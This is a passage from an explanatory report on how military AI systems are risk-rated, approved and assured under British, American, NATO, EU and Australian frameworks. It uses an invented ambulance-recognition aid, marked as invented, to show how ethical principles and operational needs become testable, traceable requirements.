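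The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements. Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment AWE and the steel company Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers set up governance and routes for escalating problems. They do not develop, test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring individual systems. An annual statement is therefore evidence that an organisation has the right processes, but much weaker evidence that any particular system works. Someone tracing the aid's 95 per cent requirement (an invented figure) would have to go beyond the Army's statement and check the project's own tests.

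The ministry describes the work as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This is a particular problem when rules rely on judgement instead of a scale, because a risk owner without expert advice has little else to guide a decision.

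The ministry concludes that its level of governance matches its level of AI activity. Its published summary omits the number of systems at each rating and the number that approvers sent back, so outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that in ordinary office work the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This does not necessarily breach the directive, which exempts common office tools where the risk is low, but no central record would show how often a document containing such information had influenced a higher-stakes decision.

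### The guidance behind the directive

Part 1 of JSP 936 contains the rules, and the ministry planned a second part with guidance on how to follow them. *Supporting Resources*, from the same training tool as the cards, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not currently public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves each rating, but not the full method teams are supposed to use to set it.

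The cards reveal some of it. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, a team starts with five questions: what it is trying to achieve, why it is using AI, who might be affected, where the system will probably operate, and how it might fail. The team keeps the answers in an evidence log and adds to them as it collects data. Part 2 also has a tool for identifying stakeholders and a page of questions for each ethical principle. For teams in a hurry, the ministry keeps a library of earlier AI projects, with the ethical concerns they raised and the controls they used. (The cards list four ratings, leaving out "severe". The directive has five, and is the text to follow.)

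The fifth question covers misuse and disuse as well as failure. Planners would misuse the aid if they took the absence of a box to mean they could attack. Disuse is easier to forget, but if analysts miss more ambulances without the aid than with it, not using it also leads to deaths, and an approver should see an estimate of those too.

The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, added an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for a law firm, describes a process map that sets out recommended activities, the evidence they require and the route for escalating problems from developers to project leaders and RAISOs. The handbook has templates for model cards, which are short, regularly updated documents describing a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. System cards do the same for the system around the model. The aid's model card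 might record its poor results on vehicles with a red crescent, and its system card would explain that an analyst checks every image. The handbook's legal and ethical material was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

### Pressure for speed

The British rules may soon change. The Ministry of Defence committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, and version 1.1 dates from November 2024, so anyone applying it may need to check for a newer version. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the ministry's leaders, is mostly about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries do. In it, the leaders also promise a new strategic approach to AI and a legal and ethical framework for its use. They plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, assurance methods that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier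 for any task".

The same emphasis appears in the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect British sensors and decision-makers to weapons. UK Defence Journal reports that one of the project's principles is that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, singles out this principle and recommends balancing speed with safeguards that keep targeting lawful and reduce harm to civilians.

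Assurance can save time, since an approver with a clear record of tests can decide sooner. But if a trial finds that analysts overlook half of the unmarked ambulances, the right response is to delay the aid. A principle that assurance must never slow things down gives people a reason not to run the trial.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the government implements military AI. Much of the testing is already mandatory on paper. Transparency seems to be the larger gap, because the public can see neither Part 2 nor the evidence behind the annual statements.

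### The United States

The strictest American approval rule depends on what a system can do. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Exemptions include certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

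Reviewing a weapon twice makes sense because little evidence exists when a project begins. In the first review, reviewers can decide whether the idea is acceptable and what the developers will have to show. In the second, they can examine the results of verification, validation and realistic operational tests.

The ambulance aid would not need either review, because it cannot select or engage a target. A rule based on function is easier to apply than a rating, since people can usually agree on whether a machine fires by itself. But it misses systems that only inform people. A faulty aid could contribute to as many deaths as a faulty weapon, yet this directive would not require a senior official to review the aid.

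For AI more generally, the department produced a responsible AI toolkit. The toolkit's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks whether a project and its vendor have budgeted for creating and updating data, model and system cards and a traceability matrix (a table linking requirements to the work that satisfies or tests them). It also asks about money for continuous monitoring and retraining, and whether the buyer and supplier have agreed who is responsible if a purchased system goes wrong. These questions are useful to ask before signing a contract, because a team that has not budgeted for updating its trace links will probably let them lapse when the project runs late.

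In December 2024 the department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people. The January 2026 strategy emphasises speed. The assessment framework that Congress ordered still keeps testing in American policy, though there are fewer independent people to oversee it.

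The framework proposed by Kapusta and colleagues would have approvers judge an argument instead of a category. Programmes on any of the department's acquisition pathways (its routes for buying equipment) could use it, but none is required to.

### NATO, the European Union and Australia

NATO leaves the approval of national systems to its members, but it has tried to give them a common standard. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in early 2023 and hoped to finish within the year. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence said the board was still developing it. A shared certificate would be valuable to a coalition. If a Canadian drone carried the British aid, Canadian commanders would need to know what the British tests covered, and at present they would have to ask for the evidence and judge it themselves.

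*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) offers practical advice to people in the armed forces. Although it comes from a NATO-affiliated centre, it carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent NATO's opinions or policies. A developer could learn from it but could not cite it as a NATO requirement.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries cooperate, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025. The agency can only advise and cannot approve a country's systems, so its work can influence an assurance level only if national ministries adopt it. The EU AI Act does impose binding duties, but it exempts purely military systems.

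Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published a method for ethical AI in 2021 that lists traceability among its five main concerns, alongside responsibility, governance, trust and law. Its three tools are a checklist developers can start with, a matrix for recording ethical risks and their treatment, and a legal and ethical assurance plan, which the contractor writes for projects with higher ethical risk. The amount of documentation grows with the risk, which is closer to an assurance level than anything in the British directive. However, the method is a technical report and does not state government policy.

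| Framework | What raises the grade | What changes with it | Who accepts the risk | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British directive | Impact and likelihood of ethical risk, assuming that controls work | The approver's rank and a few extra duties | The organisation running the project, a defence-wide body, or the second permanent secretary or a minister | Hazard analysis, tests across the ODD, data records, annual statements |
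| US Directive 3000.09 | The ability to select and engage targets without an operator | Two senior reviews | Under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Verification, validation and realistic operational tests |
| Australian method | Ethical risk found early in the project | The amount of planning and documentation | Not fixed, because the method is not policy | Checklist, risk matrix, legal and ethical assurance plan |

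### Rating the ambulance aid before and after controls

The British Ministry of Defence bases the approval level on residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls "working as intended", and explicitly rejects inherent risk as the basis. This choice can make a large difference for a system like the ambulance aid, whose main control is a person.

Suppose that drones photograph 1,000 protected vehicles in a year and that the aid misses 3 per cent of them, leaving 30 without a box. Analysts will catch some of the 30 if they inspect the unmarked vehicles. Suppose also that assessors rate the hazard severe if more than ten missed vehicles a year get past the analysts, major if the number is between two and ten, and moderate if it is below two. (All of these figures and cut-offs are invented.)

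| Share of the aid's misses that analysts catch | Protected vehicles still unmarked each year | Rating | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody checks (inherent risk) | 30 | Severe | Second permanent secretary |
| 60% | 12 | Severe | Second permanent secretary |
| 80% | 6 | Major | Defence-wide committee |
| 95% | 1.5 | Moderate | The Army |

The ethical risk assessment happens at the outset, before anyone has measured how many misses the analysts catch. The team needs a figure, so it assumes 95 per cent, because an analyst who is "working as intended" looks carefully at every vehicle. The resulting rating is moderate, and the Army approves the project. A year later, a trial with deliberately deleted boxes shows that analysts catch only 60 per cent. The residual risk was severe from the start, but the second permanent secretary never saw the project.

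The assumption also lowers the standard of evidence. Confidence only has to be commensurate with risk, so an approver who sees a moderate rating has less reason to demand an expensive trial with analysts, the only thing that could have shown the rating to be wrong. A control that exists only on paper can therefore reduce both the seniority of the approver and the amount of checking the control receives.

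Human oversight is the control most likely to cause this problem, because it is easy to write into a plan and hard to measure. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that an AI algorithm identified a school as a target in the 2026 Iran war, that the strike relied on outdated data, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. If those reports are right, a residual risk rating based on the human check working would have been far too low.

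The ministry does not intend approvers to accept controls that exist only on paper. Senior leaders must keep adequate and proportionate evidence for their decisions about ethical risk and take advice from qualified people, and teams must manage risk throughout a system's life. However, the directive lists changes to a project's scope or outputs as reasons for a new assessment, but not disappointing trial results. A conscientious team would reassess the aid anyway under its general duty to manage risk, but a team facing a deadline might call the result a training problem and keep the old rating.

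### The case for residual ratings

There are still good reasons to use residual ratings. Much military equipment could kill people without safeguards, so inherent ratings might send a large share of projects to the second permanent secretary for approval. An official with hundreds of files to approve can't read any of them closely, so the few that need attention would get less than they do now. The Ministry of Defence says it manages risks at the lowest appropriate level to balance speed of development against safeguards.

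Residual ratings also give developers an extra incentive to reduce risk through design. If the developers of the aid add a screen that makes analysts confirm each unmarked vehicle, the risk falls and the approval level may fall too. Under inherent ratings, the same work would not make approval easier. The person accepting a risk should also base the decision on the risk that soldiers and civilians will actually face, which is the risk with the controls in place.

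Inherent risk is also hard to define. The aid was designed for use with an analyst, so it is debatable whether a rating without the analyst measures the aid's "real" risk or the risk of a different system that nobody proposes to build. One could also remove the altitude warning and the training course, and each choice would give a different inherent rating. Two honest teams could agree on every fact about the aid and still disagree about its inherent risk.

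These arguments support residual ratings for tested controls. They are much weaker at the start of a project, when the residual rating is a forecast. Srivastava's rule of giving no credit for an unmeasured human reviewer would deal with most of the problem while keeping residual ratings.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to record both ratings and trace the difference between them. In the invented example, the aid's file would show "severe" before controls and "moderate" after, with one trace link from the reduction to the analysts' check and another from the check to its evidence. At the outset there would be no evidence for the second link to point to, so an approver could quickly see that the lower rating rested on an assumption.

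The approval level could then follow the inherent rating until the evidence is available. To limit the number of files sent to senior officials, the second permanent secretary could decide once, early on, which controls the project may count and what results they must achieve, and leave the later approval to the Army. This resembles the two American reviews of autonomous weapons, except that the second decision would go to someone more junior if the controls achieved the required results.

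The cut-offs would determine the result the aid needs. To keep the number of overlooked vehicles below two a year, analysts must catch more than 93.3 per cent of the 30 misses. A team could test this by deleting the boxes around 44 vehicles and mixing those images into a normal day's work. The trial would be a small burden compared with the risk of having the wrong person approve the system. If the analysts' true catch rate were only 93.3 per cent, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 44, so a perfect score would be reasonable evidence that their true rate is higher. If they missed even one, the team would need a larger trial to reach the same confidence.

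A bad result should also automatically return the decision to the higher approval authority. The approval could state that it lapses if the measured catch rate falls below the required figure, to avoid arguments about whether a failed trial counts as a material change. Where controls lower a rating by more than one step, someone outside the project should check the measurement, because the team has an interest in the lower rating.

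The Ministry of Defence already requires teams to monitor an AI system's performance in use, but for the aid they would also have to monitor the analysts. Analysts who know they are in a trial will look harder than usual, and their vigilance may fade over months of use. The team would therefore have to plant errors from time to time for as long as the aid is in service, and restore the missing boxes before any image reaches the planners.

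## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

A risk rating determines who must approve the ambulance aid, but not what the aid must do to be ethical. Britain's defence principles don't specify that either, because they apply equally to office software and weapons. The Ministry of Defence also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. Someone therefore has to work out what each principle requires of each system.

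Giving developers ethical principles to read is probably not enough. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) cites a 2018 survey in which software developers and students said how they would handle a series of ethical problems. The answers of those who had seen a professional code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not.

### Values, norms and design requirements

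The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel described the basic move in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). His "values hierarchy" has three layers, which he illustrates with housing for laying hens. At the top is a value, animal welfare. Below it are norms, which state what people should do or achieve to respect the value, such as giving each hen enough living space. At the bottom are design requirements that an inspector can check, such as a minimum floor area per hen. (European law sets this at 750 square centimetres for hens in enriched cages.)

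Designers specify the value as they move down the hierarchy, and each step adds something that the layer above did not contain. The number 750 cannot be derived from the idea of animal welfare alone, so somebody chose it using evidence about how hens behave and a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable. To justify the requirement, designers move back up the hierarchy and explain that the floor area provides living space, which in turn supports welfare.

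A requirement can be well justified and still be a poor specification. Suppose the aid's developers require every box to have a thick outline, because thick outlines help analysts notice the boxes and so help protect ambulances. An aid that meets this requirement could still miss most ambulances. Reviewers therefore need to ask both what each requirement is for and whether meeting all the requirements together would amount to respecting the value.

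A common worry about this approach is that the measure comes to replace the value. Kaas and colleagues describe how this happens with fairness. Statistical parity, one definition of fairness, requires an outcome to be equally likely for different groups. A company whose hiring software discriminates against women could satisfy it by adding a rule that selects one woman for every man, without examining why the software undervalued women.

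Even honest developers have to choose between measures of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Defenders of the system replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used a recognised measure of fairness, and they could not determine from further statistics which one mattered more for people facing a judge.

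Kaas and colleagues respond by treating a statistical result as one piece of evidence among several. Their claim that a medical tool is fair also rests on claims about who took part in its design, which meeting minutes might support. This makes the measure harder to game. It is only a partial answer, though, because minutes can show that a diverse team met but not that anyone listened to it.

### Two procedures: IEEE 7000 and VCIO

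IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. The team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including people who will never use it. To cover several ethical viewpoints, the team then asks stakeholders what benefits and harms they expect, how the system might affect people's character, and what duties it involves. The team groups the answers into values and ranks those values, and senior managers endorse the ranking.

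Next, the team writes ethical value requirements, which state what the organisation or the technology must do to respect each important value. Finally, it considers what could prevent each requirement from being met and derives system requirements to deal with those threats.

For the aid, a military doctor might name protecting the wounded as a value. An ethical value requirement could be that planners shall not treat an unboxed vehicle as cleared for attack. One threat is that an image reaches a planner who has not been trained on the aid. The resulting system requirement might be that every exported image carries a line stating that unboxed vehicles may still be protected, which a tester can check in a few minutes.

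The process produces a ranked set of values, the two kinds of requirement, and a record of how they connect. Stakeholders supply many of the values, but the organisation decides which take priority. The standard leaves project teams to set thresholds and does not explain how to design a fair or private algorithm. Conforming to it shows that a company considered the right questions, but people still have to judge whether its answers are adequate.

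The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) grades an AI system from A to G on each of six values. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann foundation, proposed it in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). A criterion defines what a value involves, an indicator is a question about whether a system meets the criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For example, one criterion for transparency is that developers disclose where their data came from. The indicator is whether they have documented the data's origin, and the observables range from full logging of all training and operating data to no records at all. The resulting grades appear on a label like the energy label on a refrigerator.

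Experts and stakeholders choose the criteria, indicators and observables in advance, and a regulator or buyer decides which grades a particular use requires. This lets a buyer compare two products, which IEEE 7000 does not. Giving each value its own letter also stops a good privacy grade from hiding poor reliability. However, somebody still has to decide how to combine each value's indicators into a single letter. The observables can also be only loosely related to the harm. The aid could earn an A for documenting its data even if the documents showed that hardly any of the ambulances in the data carried a red crescent.

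### Choices between a principle and its guidance

Both procedures leave many decisions to the people running them. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) reviews the literature on AI governance and identifies five areas in which writers of guidance make ethical choices, often without acknowledging them.

Guidance has to divide a system's life into stages. If there are too few, risks can arise at points where nobody is told to look for them, and if there are too many, the guidance becomes unwieldy and soon goes out of date. It also has to set out whom to involve, and whether to consult them or let them take part in the decisions. Finally, it needs a goal for accountability, because an audit before release is better at making developers comply with the principles, while a published assessment after release does more for openness and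 public trust.

The remaining two are the choice of audits and of what to disclose. Outside auditors are more impartial but often have less access to information than inside auditors. Audits that rely on numbers can miss how the meaning of a principle such as fairness changes between settings, and can lead people to concentrate on meeting the measure. Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details of a system secret, but Blanchard and colleagues suggest that they could still publish the criteria they use to balance secrecy against transparency.

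Existing defence guidance tends not to cover these choices. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asks teams whether they have identified their end users and stakeholders, but does not say how to decide who counts as a stakeholder, so a team could include or omit an opposing army's ambulance crews. Blanchard and colleagues similarly criticise the Australian method for naming areas of concern without explaining how to get requirements from them. As a result, individual engineers and officers make difficult ethical decisions for which they may have no training.

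Taddeo and colleagues would give these decisions to an independent ethics board. Its members would include representatives of the armed forces, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. They would discuss each question until they reached a position that they could all accept as fair.

The board works in three steps. It begins by dividing the system's life into stages and noting who is accountable at each stage and what could go wrong. The paper's example has six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement.

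The board then interprets each principle in light of its purpose, as international courts do with treaties, and writes requirements that a project must meet before it moves to the next stage. Taddeo and colleagues illustrate this with the British principle of human-centricity at the procurement stage. The project would need an analysis of ethical risks with a plan to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis, evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives, and evidence that the supplier is open about its work.

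Lastly, the board decides what to do when principles conflict. One system may be more robust than another but harder to understand, and which is better depends on how the system will be used. The board would express its decision as a tolerance threshold, which sets how strictly a project must meet a requirement in a given setting. A supplier who keeps poor records creates a gap in responsibility whether the product orders uniforms or guides weapons. The consequences are much worse for weapons, so the board would allow very little deviation from the requirement there.

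The method makes clear who decides and on what basis, which the American and Australian guidance does not. It has not yet been shown to produce requirements for a system's performance. Taddeo and colleagues call their examples purely hypothetical, since no such board wrote them, and leave open how to verify them. Most of the examples require only that an analysis exist, and the aid's developers could satisfy all of them without counting missed ambulances.

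Independence may also be hard to achieve. The paper declares that the Ministry of Defence funded the research and that Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board. These ties are no reason to reject the argument for an independent board, but people who know both military AI and ethics well will often have them.

### Athena AI: a case from Australia

Athena AI is a real Australian system, similar to the invented ambulance aid, that identifies people and objects that forces are not allowed to attack. It looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena AI's developers dealt with law and ethics from the start of the project in 2018, when they made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core performance indicators.

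A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which people had to make hard decisions based on limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The team used the scenarios to plan the user interface and to work out which rules the software had to apply. It then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. The workshops led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

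The engineers and military staff also worked through a set of questions about data, such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something. For each risk they found, they entered an action, a responsible person and a date in a matrix, which they return to at every project milestone.

Some of the resulting requirements are specific enough to check. The team can trace every neural network (the kind of learned component Athena AI uses) to its training data, settings, results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to meet. Operators can see the software's confidence in each identification and the estimated probability of blast damage. Commanders and operators need training in when to trust the output and when to cross-check it.

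Roberson and colleagues report no error rates, however, and do not compare operators with and without the system. They also give no measurement for the indicator "improved ethical decision making". Testing was still under way, including an independent evaluation by Australia's defence science organisation. The case therefore shows that a small company can do this work and connect it to design decisions, but not that fewer protected people would be attacked as a result.

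The case is also weak evidence for the Australian method as a whole. Most of its authors worked for the company or for the research centre that helped design the system's legal and ethical side. The method also drew on lessons from the project, so the project's good fit with it is unsurprising.

### Ethical assurance cases

An ethical assurance case starts from the claim that the system as a whole is acceptable and breaks it down into more specific claims. Without that overall claim, ethical requirements can easily become a long list in which nobody asks whether the whole system is acceptable. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) offers a template for such a case. The template's main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable, which the paper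 defines to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

Their example is a hypothetical driverless taxi service from a city's main railway station. The team starts by listing the benefits, the risks of harm, and the limits on people's control over their own lives. It then divides each list by the group affected, including passengers, pedestrians, human taxi drivers, the operator and the city council. Passengers might gain cheaper travel, for instance, while pedestrians might gain cleaner air but lose some privacy to the taxis' cameras.

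The team then compares the lists to see whether the distribution is fair. It looks first for any group that bears risks and gets nothing in return. Taxi drivers who lose their jobs would be in that position unless somebody compensated them. It also checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities, as it would if disabled passengers could not use the cars or poorer residents had to travel further to find affordable transport.

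Finally, specialists and affected groups, or representatives whom those groups trust, discuss what remains. They weigh their moral intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts against one another, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result. In the taxi example, they might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit. The debate about fairness then leads to a requirement with a numerical limit, and the reasons for that limit are recorded.

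This is the best reply so far to the complaint that thresholds hide trade-offs. The three lists show whose health the council weighed against whose convenience, which a limit on air pollution alone does not. This only works if people use the template honestly, and Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful groups could dominate the discussion. They recommend including the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on what everyone could accept. Somebody also has to decide which objections are reasonable, and a taxi company and a taxi driver may disagree about that.

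Porter and colleagues acknowledge that there are not yet methods for measuring several items on the lists, including psychological harm and limits on autonomy. They also leave real worked cases for later research. The template can organise a team's reasoning, but how well it works for the detail of an actual system is not yet known.

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) focuses on the lower part of the chain, where ethical concerns become numbered requirements. It adapts a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. The team names an ethical loss that stakeholders would find unacceptable, then the hazards that could lead to it, the actions that could cause each hazard, and the reasons those actions might happen. For each action, the team then writes a constraint that rules it out, design recommendations, and finally requirements. Each requirement has a trace link to its recommendation and a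 verification method.

One of their chains concerns transparency:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | Users can no longer get an understandable explanation of the system's choices |
| Hazard | Explanations are wrong |
| Unethical action | The system gives a wrong explanation |
| Possible cause | The developers used an unsuitable explanation method |
| Constraint | The system must not give a wrong explanation |
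| Recommendation | The system should provide a measure of how faithful its explanations are |
| Requirement | The system should display this measure |
| Verification | Evaluation by an algorithm |

The chain is complete, and a reviewer could follow it in either direction, but the requirement is much weaker than the constraint. An explanation is "faithful" if the factors it names are the ones that actually influenced the output. The requirement sets no minimum score for this, so a system could display a very low score beside a wrong explanation and still comply. Displaying the score serves transparency but does not prevent wrong explanations, which is another instance of the gap between justification and specification.

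Zhou and Chen apply their platform to software that shortlists job applicants. The software's supplier answers a set of ethical questions and provides evidence. Specialist validators send back answers that don't satisfy them, and a regulator then checks the result. The example illustrates the procedure but includes no data on whether the shortlists became fairer.

It also shows how a process built around users can leave out other people the AI affects. Zhou and Chen define users as those who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which here means the recruiters. Their list of stakeholders has no separate entry for the applicants, and their model of stakeholders' goals leaves out the general public. A rejected applicant may care more than anyone about how the software works, but has no obvious way to propose a requirement.

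### The British principles

The Ministry of Defence set out its five principles in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In summary, they are:

- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess the effects of AI on people, good and bad, throughout the system's life.
- **Responsibility:** it must be clear which people answer for a system and how they control it.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for this.
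- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must actively reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- **Reliability:** systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The table follows two of these down to evidence for the ambulance aid. All its figures are invented.

| Step | Bias and harm mitigation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The aid should protect all ambulances, whatever marking they carry | Analysts should know when they can rely on the aid |
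| Requirement | Within its ODD, the aid shall miss at most 5% of protected vehicles for each marking and each height band | After training, every analyst shall correctly judge at least 18 of 20 test images |
| Evidence | Counts of missed vehicles in test images, broken down by group | Test scores after training, and again after three months of use |
| Left out | Protected vehicles without a marking, and what happens after a miss | Tiredness, time pressure and the power to act on a doubt |

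### Harm mitigation: a miss rate for each group

The developers' original threshold of 95 per cent applied to all protected vehicles together, so the aid could pass while missing most of those with a red crescent. The table divides the 1,200 vehicles in the same invented test by marking and drone height. International law recognises the red crystal as a third emblem, alongside the cross and the crescent.

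| Marking | Height of drone | Vehicles tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 100–250 m | 700 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Red cross | 250–400 m | 460 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Red crescent | 100–250 m | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Red crescent | 250–400 m | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Red crystal | Any | 0 | — | Unknown |
| All | All | 1,200 | 36 | 3% |

The aid fails the new requirement in both rows for the red crescent. The row for the red crystal shows that nobody has tested that marking. Dividing the results leaves fewer vehicles in each group, and ten vehicles would be too few to establish a miss rate of 5 per cent even if the aid had found all of them.

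The team also has to decide which groups to use. It could have divided the vehicles by colour, by terrain or by whether they were moving. Each choice could reveal a failure that the others would miss, and no test set is large enough to cover every combination. The team could sensibly start by asking people who know the vehicles, such as military medics, how ambulances differ where the drone will fly.

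The results also fit the pattern Porter and colleagues look for, in which a group bears risk without benefit. Ambulances with a red cross are probably safer with the aid, but those with a red crescent may be less safe if the boxes make analysts less watchful. The average across all ambulances would still show an improvement. The team could collect more images of vehicles with a red crescent and retrain the software, or keep the aid out of countries that use that emblem until that is done.

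Even the figure of 5 per cent involves a trade-off. The software gives each possible ambulance a confidence score, and the developers choose how high the score must be before it draws a box. Suppose, using invented figures, that a high cut-off misses 3 per cent of protected vehicles and wrongly boxes 2 per cent of ordinary lorries. A low cut-off misses 1 per cent and wrongly boxes 20 per cent. Both settings meet an overall limit of 5 per cent on misses. The low cut-off protects more ambulances but gives analysts many more false boxes to delete. It may also lead planners to spare a lorry that is carrying ammunition to the front, so the choice of cut-off distributes risk between patients and soldiers.

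An engineer should not settle this alone by adjusting a threshold. The project can record the options it considered, their expected effects on each group, and who made the choice and why, then link that record to the threshold. A later reviewer who disagrees can then dispute specific points in the record.

The people most affected cannot easily join that discussion. The crews and patients at greatest risk may be on the other side of a war, and the armed forces will not show them the aid's weaknesses. Representatives, such as military medical staff or people from the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, could take part instead, under rules of secrecy if necessary. This is better than having nobody speak for those at risk, but the representatives will have influence only if the project has to answer their objections. If they sit on a board that can only advise, the threshold may already be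 fixed when the board first meets.

Even a low miss rate would leave out the ordinary cars in which families sometimes carry wounded people. The law protects these cars too, but they have no emblem for the software to find. The rate also counts an empty ambulance the same as a full one, and it doesn't measure whether a missed ambulance comes to harm, which depends on the analyst, the planner and the quality of their other information. The developers can cover some of these gaps with further requirements, such as the trial of how often analysts catch the aid's misses. Unmarked cars probably need a different safeguard, because training on emblems won't help the software recognise them.

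### Understanding: a measured ability

If the developers wrote a clear manual, recorded that every analyst had signed for it, and linked the signatures to the principle of understanding, they would have evidence that the analysts received the information, but very weak evidence that they understood it.

A better requirement describes something analysts can do. In the invented test, each analyst looks at 20 images and says whether they should rely on the aid's results for each one. Ten images are within the ODD, and the other ten show dusk, snow or a view from above 400 metres. The pass mark is 18, so an analyst who trusted the aid every time would fail with a score of 10.

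The timing of the test also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 28 of 30 analysts pass on the last day of training, but only 19 pass three months later, when the images appear unannounced in their normal work. The first result shows that the course can teach the skill, but the second is better evidence of how analysts will perform when they use the aid at work, and it suggests that they need refresher training or an on-screen warning.

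Planners also need to understand the aid, including what a missing box means. The team could test this by showing them an image with an unboxed vehicle and asking whether the aid has cleared it for attack. If several say yes, the fault may lie in the design of the image rather than in the planners. The officer who accepts the aid's risk needs to know different things, including its poor results for the red crescent.

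Those results also show a gap in the analysts' test. All the misses in the table happened within the ODD, in daylight and at permitted heights. An analyst could score 20 out of 20 by spotting snow and dusk, and still not know that the aid misses most vehicles with a red crescent. The developers should add images of such vehicles to the test, and add more images as they discover new ways the aid fails. Otherwise the trainers will teach analysts to recognise snow, and the analysts will score well without understanding how else the aid fails.

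Testing what analysts know covers only part of the principle's purpose. An analyst may realise that the aid is unreliable over a snowfield but have only five seconds for each image, or be under pressure from a commander who wants the pictures at once. Whether analysts can act on their doubts depends on their workload and their authority to hold an image back, so the project also needs requirements for both, with evidence from exercises run at a realistic pace.

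## Turning operational needs into requirements on data and models

A commander who asks for marked images while the drone is still overhead has stated a need, but a programmer cannot build anything from it until somebody turns it into statements specific enough to code and test. Software engineers have a standard way of doing this, which works well for most of the ambulance aid but fails for the part that recognises ambulances.

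### The conventional chain

The Ministry of Defence describes three levels of requirement that engineers traditionally write for software. System-level requirements cover the whole product. High-level software requirements set out what the software should do to meet its share of the system-level requirements. Low-level requirements set out how it will do this, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Trace links connect each level to the next in both directions and continue to the code and its tests.

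The table compares two functions of the aid. All its figures are invented.

| Level | Altitude warning | Ambulance detector |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The aid shall warn the analyst when the drone is more than 400 m above the ground | The aid shall help analysts recognise protected vehicles within its ODD |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall show a warning within one second of the drone passing 400 m | The software shall box at least 95% of protected vehicles |
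| Low-level requirement | Read the altimeter ten times a second, and show the warning after three readings in a row above 400 m | None |
| Code | A few lines that compare a number with 400 | A program that combines the image with millions of learned numbers |
| Test | Feed in readings of 399, 400 and 401 | Run the software on labelled images and count the boxes |

A reviewer can check the altitude warning by reading its code. Three readings take about three-tenths of a second, which is within the limit, and the tests cover both sides of 400. If the reviewer finds a line that compares the altitude with 120 instead, they can follow the upward links to see whether the line comes from a requirement.

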